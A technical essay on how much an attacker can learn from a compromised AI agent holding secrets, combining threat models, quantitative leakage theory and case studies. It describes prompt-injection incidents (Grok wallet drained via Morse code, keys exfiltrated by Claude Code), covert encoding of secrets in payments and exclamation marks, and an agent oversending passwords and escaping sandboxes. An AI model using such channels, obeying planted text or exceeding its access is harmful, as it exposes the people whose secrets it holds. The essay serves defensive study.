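# Limiting what an attacker learns from a compromised AI agent that holds secrets on untrusted machines

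## The agent, its secrets and the ways it can be compromised

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a web browser, a command line or a mail account. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern as a model that calls tools in a loop on a person's behalf. The person states a task in ordinary language, and the model then requests tool calls and receives their results until it stops. The runtime is the software around the model, which runs the tools and holds the agent's memory. The host is the machine underneath, together with whoever operates it.

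Most useful agents hold secrets. A secret here means any value that its owner wants to keep from an attacker, and a credential is a secret that grants authority, such as a password, an access token or a signing key. A compromised agent is one whose actions an attacker fully or partly controls. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that builders should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, because persistent attackers keep finding inputs that defeat defences trained into models. The paper accepts that these defences can substantially reduce successful attacks, but argues that they cannot be the only barrier. Security engineers therefore have good reason to plan for compromise and consider how much an attacker would gain once the model has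 failed.

The running example is an AI agent at a medical clinic. It runs on a server that the clinic rents from a hosting company, and it pays suppliers' invoices and sends mail. The agent holds a 256-bit signing key, with which it signs payment instructions to the bank, and a token that lets anyone who has it send mail from the clinic's account for one hour. It also holds every patient's nine-digit identity number and one yes-or-no diagnosis per patient. Nobody can guess a random 256-bit key, but an identity number has at most a billion possible values and a diagnosis has two. After a leak, the clinic can replace the key and wait for the token to expire, but it cannot replace a diagnosis.

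### Where the secrets sit

At each step the model works from its context window, which contains its standing instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. Secrets outside the window sit in files on disk and in environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts and by default passes to every program it starts. Agents also keep memory between sessions, often as readable text on disk that the agent loads automatically into each new session (*What's in Your Agent's Context?*, 2026).

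| Place | In the clinic's agent | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Identity numbers and diagnoses from records the agent has opened | The model, the company that runs the model, any relay on the way to it, the runtime, the host |
| Files | The signing key | Any tool that runs under the agent's account, the runtime, the host |
| Environment variables | The mail token | Any program the runtime starts, the runtime, the host |
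| Memory | Notes about patients and suppliers | Every later session, any tool with access to the files, the runtime, the host |

Secrets move from the lower rows of this table into the top one. Runtimes capture whatever a tool prints and pass it to the model, so a tool that prints a key while reporting an error writes that key into the context window. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) traces the most common fault in skills (small add-on packages of instructions and code) to this behavior. That fault, information exposure, accounts for 80.5% of the vulnerable skills in its study. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes a case from an agent's session logs in which a command contained a raw key as the fallback value for an environment variable. Once the command entered the transcript, the key went to the model's provider and stayed in the context across later turns. *API Secrets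 Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages as places where a pasted key may end up, all of them in systems designed to retain and retrieve text.

An agent can leak secrets without an attacker. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case from the security vendor NordLayer in which an engineer asked a coding assistant to review some changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to one access token in a configuration file. In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file, including production passwords, and sent the contents to an outside AI service each time. When a copy of the project lacked that file, the assistant fetched all of the computer's environment variables instead. NordLayer found the case with its own monitoring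 product and has an interest in the story, but the behaviour is what one would expect of a program that gathers context before it acts.

### Five attackers

Surveys sort attackers by the access they have. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes outsiders, people who can type into the agent, and insiders who reach its components. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) adds the infrastructure operator. To bound what leaks, it helps to separate five attacker positions, in roughly increasing strength.

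The weakest attacker can only write text that the agent will later read, such as a web page, an e-mail or an invoice sent to the clinic. Because a language model takes in instructions and data as a single stream of tokens, it may obey a command in the invoice, an attack called prompt injection. The attacker can change what the agent does, but sees only what the agent sends to a place the attacker can watch. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an instruction hidden in a code file made Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, read keys from a local file and send them out through a command that the product mistakenly let run without human approval. The effect can also outlast the session. In another case from the paper, text from an untrusted page got into the memory feature of the ChatGPT desktop app, which from then on sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server.

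An attacker who supplies a tool, a skill or a relay is in a better position. A malicious tool is code that runs with whatever permissions the runtime gives it, so it can open the file that holds the clinic's signing key without persuading the model of anything. According to *MalTool* (2026), the attacker usually uploads the tool to a public platform under a name and description that make it look useful. A relay forwards the agent's requests to the company that runs the model. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a relay ends the client's encrypted connection and opens its own to the provider, so it holds prompts, tool results and any credentials in them as plain text. It can also replace a harmless command in the model's reply with a hostile one, and the agent cannot detect the change.

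*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 paid relays from online marketplaces and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid and eight free relays injected malicious code, 17 touched planted decoy cloud credentials, and one used a planted private key to take cryptocurrency. Two misbehaved only after particular triggers, which a short audit would miss. These rates do not carry over to the gateways that large companies buy, because cheap and free relays are not a fair sample of them, but every relay that handles plain text has the same technical access.

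An attacker who controls the runtime no longer needs to go through the model. They can read the context window, the memory and every key the agent loads, call tools directly, and rewrite the logs. They can also switch off any filter on outgoing messages that runs inside the runtime. For a guarantee to survive this attacker, the runtime must therefore stay outside the trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Builders also cannot assume that a sandbox around the runtime will hold, since agents have already escaped environments meant to confine them, in one incident at OpenAI with no outside attacker directing them.

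The operator of the host controls the layer below the runtime. Forough and colleagues assume this attacker controls the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. Such an operator can read and modify unprotected memory, intercept unencrypted traffic, copy the machine's storage and decide whether and when the agent runs. Encrypting the disk does not protect the clinic's key from the operator, because the key must be in memory whenever the agent signs a payment. Even if the hosting company is honest, anyone who breaks into its management systems gains the same powers. Shielding memory from the host requires either cryptography or special hardware called a trusted execution environment (TEE).

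The last attacker is a supplier who altered the agent's code, its source of random numbers or its model before the clinic installed them, and who may never connect to the clinic's server. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists models with hidden behaviour that a trigger activates, software packages with names similar to genuine ones, and skill registries in which a single malicious entry spreads to every agent that installs skills automatically. Altered randomness is harder to notice, because the clinic's signed payments would still go through. Several widely used signature schemes use a new random number for each signature, and anyone who can predict that number can compute the signing key from one valid signature.

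The supplier ranks last even though the host's operator sees more, because the defences against the other four attackers will faithfully run the supplier's code. Attestation is signed evidence from the hardware of which software a TEE was started with. Forough and colleagues point out that a model poisoned before the hardware measures it will pass this check and then produce manipulated output.

### Learning a secret and using it

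An attacker can move from one class to another, for example from talking to an agent to logging in to its server. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server in March 2026, behind an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently disabled the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it, prompted an agent to reveal the key it used to call its AI model, and added their own access key so they could return. Over three weeks, the attacker used the stolen credentials to consume about $600,000 worth of model credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. The key had no spending limit, and METR's staff were used to heavy consumption and spurious error messages from their own evaluations.

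That attacker learned the credential and then no longer needed the agent or the server. In May 2026 another attacker took money from an agent's wallet without learning its private key or any other credential. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had a cryptocurrency wallet through Bankr, a service that executes transfers on command. The attacker first gave the wallet a membership token that unlocked its transfer functions, then posted a message in Morse code. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that Grok's public reply translated the message into plain English and tagged Bankr's bot, which treated the reply as an order. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr's explanation that a prompt injection got Grok to issue the transfer instruction. Bankr signed and broadcast the transfer, which moved three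 billion tokens out of the wallet. They were worth between $150,000 and $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026).

Kenney and colleagues state that an agent that holds no secret can still carry out an authorised but destructive operation. A builder can give the clinic's key to a gateway, a trusted program outside the agent that signs on its behalf. This stops the attacker from learning the key, but it does not alone stop a compromised agent from asking the gateway to sign a fraudulent payment.

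The two kinds of loss also end differently. An attacker who can only use a secret through the agent loses that ability when they lose control of the agent, and each use is subject to whatever limits and records the bank or the gateway imposes. However, signatures made during the attack can remain valid afterward. An attacker with one hour of control could have the agent sign payment instructions dated months ahead. Replacing the software on the server would not cancel those instructions, so limiting the damage depends on the instructions expiring or the bank capping them.

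A credential that an attacker has learned can remain valid after the flaw that exposed it is fixed. Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) reports that on 17 February 2026 somebody used a compromised publishing token to release an altered version of Cline, a popular coding agent, on the npm software registry. The altered version installed another program on users' machines and stayed up for about eight hours, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. The security researcher Adnan Khan, in *Clinejection*, had found that text planted in a public bug report could reach the agent that sorted Cline's reports and lead to the theft of such tokens. He dates that flaw from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026. If the token was stolen this way, it still worked eight days after the flaw was fixed.

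A private fact, such as a diagnosis, grants no authority that an attacker could use, so the harm comes entirely from the attacker learning it.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The problem of letting a program use a secret without letting it pass the secret on is much older than AI agents. Butler Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program written by somebody else. Even if the service can reach nothing beyond that data, it may leak the data to its owner. Lampson called the task of preventing this the confinement problem. He remarked that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves the customer no evidence.

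Lampson's list of possible leaks begins with plain ones, such as the service writing the customer's data to a file that the service's owner can open. The service can also encode the data in the amount of the customer's bill, because the owner must receive a copy. Lampson estimated that if the customer restricts the form of the bill, the service can still leak "a few bits or tens of bits" through it. He classed the bill as a legitimate channel that the service misuses. He defined covert channels as those that nobody intended to carry information at all, such as the service's effect on the speed of the machine.

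The clinic is in the customer's position, the compromised agent is the service, and the attacker is the service's owner. If the attacker is one of the clinic's suppliers, it sees each payment arrive. If nobody at the clinic would question a change in the last three digits of an amount, the agent can hide three digits of a secret in each payment. It can then send one patient's identity number in three payments and the whole signing key, which has at most 78 decimal digits, in 26. It can reveal whether a patient has a particular diagnosis in a single payment, by making the number of cents odd or even.

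Lampson's remedy was to let the customer determine everything that goes into such channels. The customer computes the bill from published prices, and the service may accept or reject it. Where this is too demanding, he suggested that a customer who can tolerate some leakage limit the capacity of the channel instead. He also saw that if a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, the customer must confine that one too. This rule is hard to follow for an agent, because it calls other programs constantly.

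How much a bound on capacity helps depends on the secret. It helps a great deal with the signing key, because if the clinic replaces the key after every ten payments, the attacker in the example never holds more than 30 of its 78 digits. But Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, points out that a bound on bits limits harm only if the sender will not use those bits to send the most damaging fact available. An ordinary program has no reason to prefer one fragment of a record to another, but a capable agent in league with the receiver can pick out the one predicate that matters, such as whether a patient has a particular diagnosis, and send only its value. For the clinic's diagnoses, then, even one bit per patient is too much. His argument supposes that the two sides share enough common knowledge to settle on the same predicate without discussing it. A compromised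 agent hardly needs that, because the attacker can define the code in the planted text. He accepts that the classical reasoning still holds where harm is spread over many bits.

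## Measuring what an attacker learns

Lampson proposed capping the capacity of any channel that nobody can close. Such a cap supports a guarantee that holds however the agent behaves, and the proof takes a few lines.

Suppose an attacker gets one try at guessing a secret. Before observing anything, they do best to name the most likely value, so their chance of success equals that value's probability. This is 1 in 2^256 for the clinic's signing key and, if all nine-digit numbers are equally likely, one in a billion for a patient's identity number. Geoffrey Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, calls this chance the secret's vulnerability. The attacker's view is everything they observe while watching the agent: the wording and arrival time of each message, and the messages that never come. If the view can take at most 2^k different values, the chance of a correct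 guess grows by at most a factor of 2^k. Leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the actual growth factor, so it is at most k bits.

### The 2^k bound

Write P(x) for the probability that the secret is x, and P(y | x) for the probability that the attacker's view is y when the secret is x. An attacker who sees y does best to name the x for which P(x) · P(y | x) is largest. Adding this up over all views gives the attacker's chance of success:

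chance with the view = Σ_y max_x P(x) · P(y | x) ≤ Σ_y max_x P(x) ≤ 2^k · max_x P(x)

The first inequality holds because P(y | x) is at most 1. Replacing it with 1 makes every term of the sum equal to max_x P(x), and there are at most 2^k terms. The factor max_x P(x) is the attacker's chance of guessing x without the view.

The proof discards P(y | x), the only term that depends on the agent's behaviour, so the bound holds for an honest agent, an agent that follows instructions planted in an invoice, and an agent whose runtime or model an attacker has replaced. An informal argument gives the same bound. An attacker who sees nothing could pick one of the 2^k possible views at random and act on it. The pick would be right with probability 1/2^k, so seeing the real view can raise the attacker's chance of success by at most a factor of 2^k.

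*Fuzzy Extractors* (Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2008) proves the same bound for an attacker who already knows something related to the secret. In that case the factor applies to whatever chance the attacker started with. This helps show that a builder has to count only the choices left to the agent. The attacker's own messages to the agent add nothing, because the attacker already knows them. Similarly, a supplier who knows the amount due learns nothing new from a payment of exactly that amount. A code that the attacker hid in the agent beforehand doesn't increase how much a message can carry. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) shows that a message with K possible forms carries at most log2 K bits even when sender and receiver share a key.

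A builder can easily miss some of those choices. The last three digits of each payment, which nobody at the clinic questions, have 1,000 possible values, or 10.0 bits. If the agent can also pick the minute of the day at which the payment goes out, that choice has 1,440 possible values and adds 10.5 bits, so a builder who counted only the digits would have missed more than half of the leak. A gateway that fixes both the format and the timing of messages can hold the agent to a chosen k. The bound is useless against an attacker who controls the host, because that attacker can read the key from memory.

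The bound is also an average over views, and a single view can be far worse than the average. For example, an agent might send one bit that is 1 only if a patient's identity number is exactly 123456789. The attacker's chance of guessing the number rises from one in a billion to two in a billion, as the bound allows, but in the rare case that the bit is 1, the attacker knows the number. A lemma in *Fuzzy Extractors* limits how likely such views are. If the view leaves 216 bits of uncertainty about a key on average, it leaves at least 196 bits with a probability of at least 1 − 1/2^20, so it leaves fewer at most about one time in a million.

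### Why an average number of bits can mislead

Mutual information, from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, is a common alternative measure. Shannon entropy is the average of log2(1/P(x)) over the possible secrets, which is roughly the number of bits needed on average to transmit the secret. Mutual information is the average amount by which this entropy falls once the attacker has the view. Min-entropy depends only on the most likely value and is log2(1/max_x P(x)). Min-entropy leakage is the min-entropy before the view minus the min-entropy after it, which is log2(1/V), where V is the attacker's average chance of guessing the secret in one try given the view. If all values of the secret are equally likely, the two entropies are equal before a leak, but they can differ enormously afterward.

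Smith demonstrates this with two small programs, defined for secrets of any length. For the clinic's 256-bit key, the all-or-nothing program outputs the whole key if the key is a multiple of 8, and the number 1 otherwise. The slicing program always outputs the last 33 bits of the key.

| | All-or-nothing program | Slicing program |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 32.2 bits | 33 bits |
| Shannon entropy left | 223.8 bits | 223 bits |
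| Attacker's chance in one guess | about 1 in 8 | 1 in 2^223 |
| Min-entropy leakage | about 253 bits | 33 bits |

The slicing program is slightly worse by mutual information, even though it leaves the key safe from guessing while the all-or-nothing program reveals the key one time in eight. An auditor who reported that an agent "leaks 32 bits out of 256" would be reassuring the clinic based only on an average. Counting views would have exposed the problem, since the all-or-nothing program has more than 2^253 possible outputs.

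The order of averaging and taking logarithms matters for the same reason. *Fuzzy Extractors* gives the example of a 1,000-bit secret that the attacker learns completely half the time and not at all otherwise. The attacker can guess the secret with probability just over one half, so it has slightly less than one bit of security, but averaging the two min-entropies, 0 and 1,000, gives 500 bits.

Noisy channels raise the same difficulty. Suppose the attacker reads one bit from how long the agent takes to reply, and other activity on the machine makes one reading in four wrong. Shannon's capacity for this channel is 0.19 bits per reading. But if the attacker uses it to learn which of two equally likely diagnoses a patient has, one reading raises the chance of guessing correctly from 1 in 2 to 3 in 4, a leakage of 0.58 bits. Min-capacity bounds this improvement in guessing. It is the largest min-entropy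 leakage that a channel allows for any starting distribution of the secret, and it equals the logarithm of the sum, over all outputs, of the highest probability with which each output can occur, here log2(0.75 + 0.75). Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014), in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, recall that min-capacity is never below Shannon capacity, and that the two are equal when the channel has no randomness. A capacity figure for a timing channel is therefore safe to use as k only if it is the min-capacity.

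Smith acknowledges that the attacker's chance of success in one guess is still a crude measure. He compares the all-or-nothing program with one that always outputs everything except the last three bits of the key. Both leak about 253 bits. If the attacker may guess several times, the second program's output lets them find the key within eight guesses. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the all-or-nothing program may be more dangerous, because its output shows the attacker whether a guess is worth making. The one-guess measure still gives a limit for several guesses, since the chance of success in m guesses is at most m times the chance in one.

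### Later processing and repeated messages

The data-processing inequality says that processing a message after it leaves the agent cannot increase what it reveals about the secret. An attacker who held the original message could simulate the processing alone, so the processed version cannot help more than the original. A builder can therefore limit leakage at one narrow point and ignore what mail servers, relays and the attacker's own analysis do afterwards, as long as none of them has separate access to the secret. Alvim and colleagues also cite a converse, which states that if one channel never leaks more than another, whatever the attacker knows and wants, then it is equivalent to the other channel followed by some further processing.

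The inequality also applies to the agent's input. If the agent sees only the last four digits of an identity number, no output channel, however wide, can reveal more than those 13.3 bits. The agent may also hold data that points to a secret it has never seen, such as a prescription that suggests a diagnosis. Alvim and colleagues prove that the channel's capacity bounds this indirect leakage too, however the data and the secret are correlated. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) replaces their bound with an exact formula.

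When the agent sends several messages, the numbers of possible views multiply, so the bits add. Ten payments with three free digits each can form 10^30 sequences, or 99.7 bits, and the attacker still has to guess 156 bits of the signing key. If the agent also chooses the minute of each payment, ten payments carry 204.6 bits, and the total exceeds the key's length at the thirteenth. The sum holds even if the attacker changes tactics between messages, because each new instruction depends only on what the attacker has already seen and creates no additional views.

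Adding up the bits leaked by each answer gives the worst case, and some sequences of questions leak far less. Smith contrasts two kinds of yes-or-no question about a secret, each of which leaks one bit when asked once. Suppose a gateway will answer 20 questions about an identity number. If each question asks whether the number equals a particular value, there are only 21 possible outcomes, and the attacker's chance of guessing the number ends at 21 in a billion. If each asks whether the number is larger than a given value, the attacker can halve the range every time, so 20 answers distinguish 2^20 cases. A compromised agent will choose the halving questions, so a builder who lets it choose should budget a full bit per answer. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) gives upper and lower bounds for several ways of combining channels, for readers who need something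 tighter than the sum.

A count over the whole sequence also avoids the mistake of checking messages one by one, which Pandey and colleagues warn auditors about. Two messages can each look exactly like normal traffic even when the pair does not, so an auditor who checks them separately may miss the information they carry together.

Each secret has its own leakage budget, which covers all leaks for as long as the secret matters. When the clinic replaces its signing key, leaks about the old key no longer count, but leaks about an identity number add up over the patient's lifetime.

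### The clinic's secrets

| Secret | Uncertainty at the start | Leaked | Attacker's chance in one guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing key | 256 bits | 40 bits | 1 in 2^216 |
| Identity number | 29.9 bits | 20 bits | 1 in 954 |
| Diagnosis, even odds | 1 bit | 1 bit | certain |

After a 40-bit leak, the key is for practical purposes as hard to guess as before. But a 20-bit leak gives the attacker a 1 in 954 chance of guessing the nine-digit identity number on the first try. If a website accepts the number as proof of identity and allows ten attempts, the chance rises to about 1 in 95. If the attacker already knows the first three digits, only a million numbers remain, or 19.9 bits, and the same 20-bit leak is enough to reveal the number.

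Min-entropy leakage, the one-guess measure, understates the damage from leaking a diagnosis when the condition is rare. If one patient in 500 has it, an attacker who always guesses "healthy" is right 99.8% of the time. Learning the diagnosis raises that to 100%, which counts as a leakage of only about 0.003 bits.

### When one bit is enough

Schroeder de Witt's warning that a capable sender can use its few bits to send the most damaging fact applies to more than diagnoses. That fact may not be on anyone's list of secrets. For example, one bit can reveal whether the bookkeeper who checks the clinic's payments is away this week, and an attacker with a fraudulent invoice ready might prefer that bit to 40 bits of the signing key.

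Sending only the value of one agreed fact can be seen as data compression, and Schroeder de Witt accepts that the classical theory always allowed a leaking program to use any code. He considers the choice of what to keep new, because a capable agent can make that choice according to the harm that follows. He also expects better models to widen the gap. More capable defenders get better at monitoring and at reducing capacity, but a sender can respond to lower capacity by picking a smaller and more harmful fact.

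He concludes that a leakage bound limits harm only if at least one of three further conditions holds:

- the sender is not strategic, meaning that it does not choose what to send by its consequences;
- the sender and the receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact;
- the remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

An attacker who controls the clinic's agent supplies both the strategy and the code, so only the condition on capacity is left. Entropy is the wrong measure here, for the reason Smith gave. The noisy timing channel above meets the condition because its capacity is 0.19 bits and an even-odds diagnosis has one bit of entropy. It still raises the attacker's chance of guessing the diagnosis from 1 in 2 to 3 in 4. For the rare illness, the entropy is only 0.02 bits, and an agent that departs from its routine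 only when the patient is ill reveals the diagnosis completely while sending 0.02 bits on average. Schroeder de Witt himself says that for facts like these the condition amounts to removing the channel, and he is right about the diagnosis.

### Weighting secrets by their value

Leakage theory can represent harm with a gain function g(w, x), which gives the attacker's gain from making move w when the secret is x. A move might be guessing the whole secret, guessing part of it or doing nothing. The attacker's expected gain is the maximum of Σ_x P(x) · g(w, x) over all moves w. The g-leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which the attacker's view increases this expected gain. If the gain is 1 for guessing the whole secret correctly and 0 otherwise, g-leakage equals min-entropy leakage.

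If no gain is negative, the proof of the 2^k bound goes through almost unchanged:

gain with the view = Σ_y max_w Σ_x P(x) · P(y | x) · g(w, x) ≤ 2^k · max_w Σ_x P(x) · g(w, x)

The general form of this result, which Alvim and colleagues call the Miracle Theorem, is that min-capacity bounds g-leakage for every such gain function and every starting distribution. So even if the agent picks the worst fact, the attacker gains at most the factor 2^k. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) notes that the largest leakage over all gain functions and starting distributions equals min-capacity exactly. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) define a similar measure in terms of guessing. Their maximal leakage is the largest growth in the chance of guessing any function of the secret. These functions include any single predicate that an agent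 might choose to send.

Schroeder de Witt distinguishes his claim from this literature because its models have the analyst fix the gain function in advance, whereas strategic agents choose for themselves which fact to send. This difference matters less than he suggests, because the theorem covers every gain function at once. His conclusion still holds, but because the theorem limits a ratio. Doubling can turn a chance of one half into certainty, even though it leaves a tiny expected gain tiny.

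In an example from Alvim and colleagues, a system stores 1,000 random passwords of 10 bits each and reveals one of them with its owner's name. The chance of guessing the whole list rises from 1 in 2^10000 to 1 in 2^9990, while the chance of guessing some user's password rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. Both increases are a leakage of exactly 10 bits. Because this measure doesn't distinguish the two cases, they also study additive leakage, which is the expected gain after the view minus the expected gain before it. It is negligible for the whole list and about 0.999 for a single password. If gains are sums of money, additive leakage is the amount the attack brings in, which an attacker can compare with the attack's cost. Suppose a correct identity number is worth $50 to a fraudster who has one guess. After a leak of 20 bits, the guess is worth about five cents, and each further bit doubles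 that until the number is certain.

A builder can thus test Schroeder de Witt's worry case by case, by estimating what the attacker could expect to gain with no leak and multiplying by 2^k to bound the gain from a k-bit leak. If exactly one of the clinic's 500 patients has the rare condition, an attacker who wants to name that patient has a 1 in 500 chance with a blind guess. Three leaked bits raise this to at most 8 in 500, however cleverly the agent chooses them, and naming the patient with certainty takes nine bits. A small leak does little harm in this case, but a single bit is enough if the attacker wants to know whether one particular person has the condition.

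The ratio breaks down when an attacker's expected gain without a leak is zero. Suppose a blackmailer gains by accusing a patient who is ill and loses at least as much by accusing one who is healthy. With no information, the blackmailer's best move is to accuse nobody, so the expected gain is zero, and no multiple of zero bounds the gain after a leak. The difference between the two gains is still meaningful, and for a given patient it is 1/500 of the blackmailer's prize. That average is low because most patients are healthy. For a patient who is ill, one bit exposes the diagnosis completely, so the clinic should set its limit for that patient rather than for the average one.

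### Attackers with limited computing power

The 2^k bound holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Smith adopts this worst case deliberately, but notes that a real attacker may be unable to work out efficiently which secrets fit a given output. For the clinic's signing key, the worst case is too strict to be useful. The bank checks signatures with a public verification key, which in the usual signature schemes determines the signing key, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could calculate the signing key without any leak. The 216 bits that remain after a 40-bit leak protect the key only because real attackers have limited computing power.

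The guessing argument also applies to attackers with limited computing power. Anyone who can forge a signature with the help of k leaked bits could instead guess those bits, run the same attack and succeed at least 1/2^k as often. So if every feasible attack without the leak succeeds with probability at most p, every feasible attack with the leak succeeds with probability at most 2^k · p. According to *Leakage-Resilient Cryptography from Minimal Assumptions*, this is why many kinds of cryptographic scheme tolerate a small leak without special design, and why schemes with a larger security margin tolerate more.

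For a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, a common choice for signatures, the best general attack known has a chance of about T²/2^256 of succeeding after T steps, so it needs around 2^128 steps. Leaking 40 bits multiplies that chance by at most 2^40. If no better attack exists, a forger still needs about 2^108 steps, which is infeasible. The clinic has lost 20 bits of its safety margin, half the number that leaked.

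The attacker's view has to include the signatures. A scheme that uses a new random number for each signature allows about 2^256 different signatures on the same payment instruction, so an agent that chooses those numbers can use up the whole leakage allowance with one valid signature.

The attacker's limited computing power also helps the clinic when the 2^k bound gives no protection, as with a one-gigabyte nightly backup, which can take 2^(8 billion) different values. If a gateway encrypts the backup with a key that the agent never held, an attacker who intercepts it learns little beyond its size and the time it was sent. This guarantee depends on the cipher being hard to break and on the gateway running the genuine cipher. The 2^k bound requires neither assumption.

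## Keeping secrets where the agent cannot read them

An agent cannot leak more than it has taken in, so the surest way to limit a leak is to keep the secret away from the agent. This takes engineering work and makes the agent somewhat less useful, but experiments from 2026 suggest that even a well-trained model often fails to protect a secret it has read. A secret that the model can read should therefore count as exposed, even if the model refuses every request for it.

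### What ordinary answers reveal

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight commercial models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The researchers gave each model a random number of up to eight digits and told it never to reveal, hint at or encode the number. The models refused all 160 direct requests for it. The researchers then made harmless requests, such as one for 20 random four-digit numbers, and trained a small language model, the decoder, to guess the secret from the replies. For training, they used replies from models whose secrets they had chosen themselves. An attacker could do the same, because anyone can give a commercial model made-up secrets, study its replies, and then write to a victim whose agent runs on that model.

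With two-digit secrets, the decoder recovered every test number from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only a hundred such numbers exist and its training data included all the test values. Four-digit secrets are a harder test. In the most successful attack, the attacker asks the model for a hundred random four-digit numbers, guesses the secret's first digit from the reply, asks for a hundred numbers that begin with that digit, and repeats this through the last digit. This recovered the whole number from Claude Opus 4.6 in 82% of trials, using decoders that were not trained on the test numbers. A blind guess succeeds one time in 10,000, so by the one-guess measure the replies leaked 13.0 of the secret's 13.3 bits. A simpler attack recovered the whole number from Gemini 3.1 Pro in 44% of trials. With eight-digit secrets, the best attack recovered 41% of the individual digits, compared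 with 10% by chance.

No decoder beat chance on secrets of four or more digits from Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5.4 nano, although Grok 4.1 Fast leaked one-digit secrets almost every time. Fairoze and colleagues explain the difference by suppression. A model that suppresses the secret 7342 avoids writing that number even in a list of random numbers, which distorts the list enough for a decoder to notice. The two resistant models hardly avoided the secret at all. Two other findings fit this explanation. Decoders could not read other numbers of the same length in the context, and the decoder for Claude Opus 4.6 got 5% of the digits right under a one-line instruction but 64% under a long, formal confidentiality policy. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every wording, and the strong correlation between suppression and leakage across the eight models comes mainly from the gap between the leaky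 and the resistant ones, so the mechanism is plausible but not settled. A builder who responds to a leak with a sterner instruction may make it worse.

These figures are the best results over many prompts and decoders. Requests for lists of numbers produced most of the leakage, while creative writing and conversation produced none that the decoders could detect. An agent that answers a clinic's mail, for example, will rarely write a hundred random numbers for a stranger. The attacker must also know the secret's length, and the instruction must single out the secret.

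The researchers found a weaker signal in everyday text. They put a random selection of facts about one user, such as health conditions and financial events, into the context of Claude Opus 4.6 and set it routine writing tasks. A decoder judged from the resulting text whether a given fact had been in the context. It flagged 64% of the facts that were there and 32% of those that were not. A second model that looked only for explicit mentions found 8%, with a false-alarm rate of 2.4%. Tuned to the same false-alarm rate, the decoder found 14%.

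An attacker who can plant text in the agent's input does much better. In their last experiment, the researchers gave a personal-assistant agent a memory file containing a random nine-digit US Social Security number, as long as the clinic's identity numbers. The agent never disclosed the number on request. The planted text told it to write the first digit as that many exclamation marks, and a follow-up message asked for the other digits the same way. The attack recovered all nine digits in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude usually wrote out the plain number before encoding it, which a filter might have caught, but Gemini never did.

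### Credentials that agents give away

A password needs to reach only one place, but agents often send it elsewhere. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi et al., 2026) gave agents account data for 15 fictional services and built sign-in pages for them. Half of the pages were genuine, and the rest had a fault, such as a misspelled domain, a certificate warning or an unencrypted connection. The study counted a leak when the agent submitted account data to a faulty page, and a false refusal when it submitted nothing to a genuine one.

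When the user asked the agent to sign in through a given link, leak rates across seven models ranged from 19.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 76.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and false refusals stayed below 14%. When the agent only had to sort an inbox, without being asked to sign in, every model leaked less and refused more. Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, but its false refusal rate rose from 6.6% to 88.3%, so it protected the passwords mostly by not using them.

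In the first setting, more than a third of that model's leaks came from accepting the correct domain over an unencrypted connection, which it did in 90.6% of such cases. An attacker would need to be on the network path to exploit this. Most models did better when given the official domains and an instruction to compare them. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and it also completed more genuine sign-ins. A 22% leak rate is still far too high for a password, especially since ordinary code can do this simple comparison without error.

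Agents also leak credentials through their own tools. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* examined a random sample of 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on a public marketplace. The researchers searched the sample for signs of credential handling and ran the 3,156 suspicious skills in a sandbox with planted fake credentials. They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, with 1,708 problems in total. They judged 83 of these skills malicious and the rest careless. In 92.5% of the affected skills, the credential became exploitable when the skill ran. One skill for Google's office software printed both its access token and the token that renews it, and the runtime would have passed both to the model. Even after developers removed hard-coded keys from 107 repositories, the keys remained in more than 50 independent copies.

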